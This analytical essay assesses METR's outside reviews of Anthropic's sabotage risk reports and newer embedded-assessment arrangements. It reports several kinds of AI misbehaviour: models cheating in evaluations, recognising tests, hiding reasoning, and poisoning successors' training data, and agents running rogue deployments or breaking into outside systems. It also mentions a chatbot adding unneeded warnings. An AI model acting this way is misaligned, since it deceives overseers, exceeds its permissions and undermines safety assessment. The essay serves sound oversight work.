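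Researchers still aren't certain whether evaluators' values or interests bias their analyses. The immigration dispute can't settle this, partly because the participants had little at stake, while a developer may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from a release. Researchers can randomly assign who pays analysts, though not their politics. An independent institute could give 60 analysts the same evaluation data, telling a random half that the developer was paying them and the other half that a critic of the developer was. If the analysts who were told the developer was paying consistently reported lower rates of harm, that would be better evidence of bias than the immigration study could provide. The institute should publish the data and code, and invite somebody who doubts the result to check them.

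## Outside review of developers' safety reports

Developers keep much of the evidence for their safety reports confidential, so most people who doubt a report can't check it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer can still show the evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes an opinion. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did such a review for Anthropic three times between October 2025 and May 2026.

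A reviewer could improve a safety report by catching a factual error, getting the developer to repair a weak argument, giving people reason to be more or less confident in the conclusion, or changing the verdict. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a developer might correct every number in a report without fixing a bad argument, and the conclusion might be true even though the argument for it is bad.

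### October 2025: a mistaken answer about training

Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Part of its argument was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so people or programs reading that reasoning would probably notice a plan for sabotage.

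For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, sample data from alignment tests and a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also listed the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several were about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

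Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the most important error in the three cases, because the argument depended on trusting what the model wrote. Someone with only the public report would have been unlikely to find it.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers. This is a good check because it doesn't rely entirely on the company's official account, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

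An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop isn't an exact count of those fixed. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals without putting them into words. It was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors had found planted faults, because those faults were common and easy to trigger, and METR was worried about rare and subtle ones. These doubts slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

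Anthropic's internal team also criticised parts of the argument but accepted its conclusion. METR read a draft of the internal review near the start of its own work, so the two reviews don't independently confirm the conclusion.

### March 2026: a model that may have recognised the tests

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the unredacted text and a draft internal review, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to support some of Anthropic's claims.

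METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR therefore recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

While measuring the models' abilities, the reviewers themselves had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. They warned that they had used different equipment and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. Still, the cheating was one of several kinds of minor misbehaviour that made them suspect the assessment had missed others.

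METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the model's system card, three of the 16 had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but didn't know how much. The five may also have misunderstood the original question. But unless Anthropic also asked the other 11 to reconsider, the follow-up could only reduce the number who said yes.

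In another case, Anthropic published a worrying result about how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then privately told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than the result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught, and both changes seem right.

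METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of bad goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. It still had doubts about the alignment assessment and the survey.

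METR published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommended that people read the first review, since it describes the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Publishing that review keeps the original weaknesses on record even after Anthropic has fixed them.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

In the last case, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR judged that the section didn't adequately support this conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also said the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

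METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. This hardly affects the statistics. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the result is compatible with up to about 17% of staff thinking yes (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 15 employees, the figure is 18%. The small sample is a much bigger problem than the miscounted answer, though the mistake suggests that nobody checked the summary carefully against the data.

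METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed with it based only on the evidence in the section. It also relied on its own evaluations, which suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and on the lack of public reports of the model doing so. This position is consistent, but anyone who hears only that "METR agreed" will overestimate how convincing METR found Anthropic's argument.

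The March verdict also relied on events after the model's release. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The absence of reports is weaker evidence if problems could go unnoticed. People would probably notice if a model automated a whole field of research, but smaller failures can go unseen for longer. Anthropic, for example, had to search its own transcripts to find that Claude models had entered outside companies' systems. METR's opinion also came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4.6.

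### What the reviews improved

| Review | Error caught | Reasoning repaired | Confidence adjusted | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Wrong answer about training pressure | Anthropic revised parts of the report | METR's fell slightly | No |
| March 2026 | Overstated survey result | Anthropic's revision led METR to drop two significant issues | METR remained uncertain about one main claim | No |
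| May 2026 | Missing answer counted as negative | METR expected a revised public version | METR didn't accept the case as Anthropic presented it | No |

The reviews caught errors and led to better arguments. They also gave readers reasons to trust some claims less, though it's harder to tell whether the reviews made Anthropic less confident. The company later changed its overall rating from "very low" to "low", but cited recent incidents as the reason.

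These three reviews don't show how often outside review changes a verdict. None of them changed one, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about 63%. The sample also isn't random, because all three reviews involved the same reviewer and the same developer, which volunteered. The verdicts may have survived because they were correct, because METR was lenient, or because Anthropic submitted only conclusions it expected to survive.

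The number of errors caught is also hard to interpret without knowing how many METR missed, or how many Anthropic would have found without help. A developer could learn more by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers find. It could also give the same draft to two teams working separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

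a × b / c.

Suppose the first team finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. But the formula assumes that the errors one team finds are no more likely than others to be found by the other team. Teams with the same training will tend to find the same errors, which can make a report look cleaner than it is. If eight errors were on both lists, the teams would have found 14 and the estimated total would fall to 15, even if the true total was still 20.

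### Scoring the arrangements

Another way to judge outside review is by Longino's four norms: public venues for criticism, uptake of that criticism, public standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Since October 2026, developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies, which is called embedded assessment. The table compares METR's March review with two of these newer arrangements. The scores are rough, and those for the newer arrangements are based mainly on the arrangements' terms.

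| Norm | METR's March 2026 review | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public venues | Partly met: Anthropic could veto publication | Mostly met: no veto, but redactions | Partly met: no results on internal-only models |
| Uptake | Mostly met: Anthropic revised its report | Too early to score | Too early to score |
| Public standards | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
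| Tempered equality | Poorly met | Poorly met, despite better access | Poorly met |

Anthropic never used its veto in March, and METR made only one small change to protect confidential information. Under the October terms, Anthropic has given up the veto but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic also gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams.

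A reviewer can get better access without the public seeing more evidence. In March, Anthropic redacted five passages that had little influence on METR's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The subject may explain part of the difference, since details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help its competitors. METR listed important evidence that it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

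OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can see models' unedited reasoning but needs OpenAI's approval for anything more. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If these are more capable than the released models, they may carry the most risk, yet the public will learn least about them. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

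Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may explain publicly how its conditions limited the work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but is harder to justify for a misleading estimate of risk.

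The earlier reviews do best on uptake, because anyone can compare the versions and see what changed. METR also dropped several objections after Anthropic sent it more information. Some of that information is still private, so outsiders can't always judge whether METR was right to drop them.

One criticism, about models recognising tests, has lasted longer. METR warned in October 2025 that the model might recognise when it was being tested, and said in March 2026 that Anthropic still hadn't analysed the effects in enough depth. By late 2026 Anthropic was measuring this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema still wanted to know more about its effects. Anthropic has responded to this criticism more slowly than to requests for clearer wording.

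**Public standards.** METR publishes definitions of the labels it gives to issues in a report. An issue is "critical" if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty but isn't likely to change that conclusion, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to matter. The reviews contain no comparable definition of "very low" risk. METR also complained in March that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a developer can describe almost any bad result as compatible with low risk.

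**Tempered equality.** The developer decides whom to invite and what they can see. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. Neither company has to keep hosting reviewers it finds too critical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let the companies withdraw without any public notice, challenged redactions only when it had strong reasons, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says it made these choices partly because it needs good relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

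METR still concluded in the report that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents couldn't have made these deployments very hard to stop. So reviewers who depend on companies' goodwill can publish bad news, though it is difficult to know what they would have published without that dependence.

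### How close should a reviewer be?

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this acknowledgement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants, if they applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

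Payment is less of a concern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for this work, although companies provide access to models and credits for using them. Friendship could still make a reviewer less willing to publish a harsh judgement. Even a reviewer who is willing to criticise Anthropic may overlook what its staff overlook if they share the same training.

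METR's record is some evidence that the two organisations don't think alike. METR challenged Anthropic's reliance on written reasoning, its alignment tests and its staff survey. But it mostly kept to questions that Anthropic had chosen. The sabotage reports were about catastrophes and excluded harms such as politically biased content. Even a perfect review of them would not have covered whether a chatbot adds extremism warnings to questions about fasting. This isn't a fault in METR's work, but a broader group of reviewers wouldn't be enough if the developer still decided what they reviewed.

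There is also a good case for evaluators working closely with developers. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but it also wants them to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have prevented the recent attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work, but the argument is sound, since evaluators can't examine a failure during training if they first see the model months later.

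GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case and adds that evaluators can see sensitive material more securely inside a company than outside it. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. By those standards, a six-week pilot is only a start. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

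The October 2025 review supports the case for expertise. METR caught the error about training pressure because it knew that such pressure could make written reasoning misleading, and it had enough access to ask about it. A general auditor might have accepted the first answer. Reviewers need technical knowledge and access to do this, but they don't need friends at the company. A developer could keep METR and add people from fields with different habits, such as fraud investigation or aviation safety. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Reviewers with no ties to the company could handle disputes over redactions.

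### Can a model judge the research instead?

A developer might avoid the influence of reviewers' friendships by having an AI model judge safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability on 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had already compared. The best model chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. This is only weak evidence that the model had any skill at the task, because random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often.

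Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score reliably below 50% would mean that a model tends to prefer what the experts reject. With 92 pairs, though, a score has to fall to about 40% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

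The human agreement rate of 77% is not very high either. If chance agreement is 50%, it corresponds to about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who know the field therefore often disagree about which safety research is better, so one reviewer's opinion of a developer's argument deserves some caution even if she has no conflict of interest.

*TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals would have made AI systems safer. METR recommended in March that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, such as looking for training tasks that reward power-seeking, and have people verify the results. This is sensible for narrow checks, although Kohli's experiment showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. For a whole safety argument, a second human team would be better, provided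 it came from a different background and wrote down its opinion before reading METR's.
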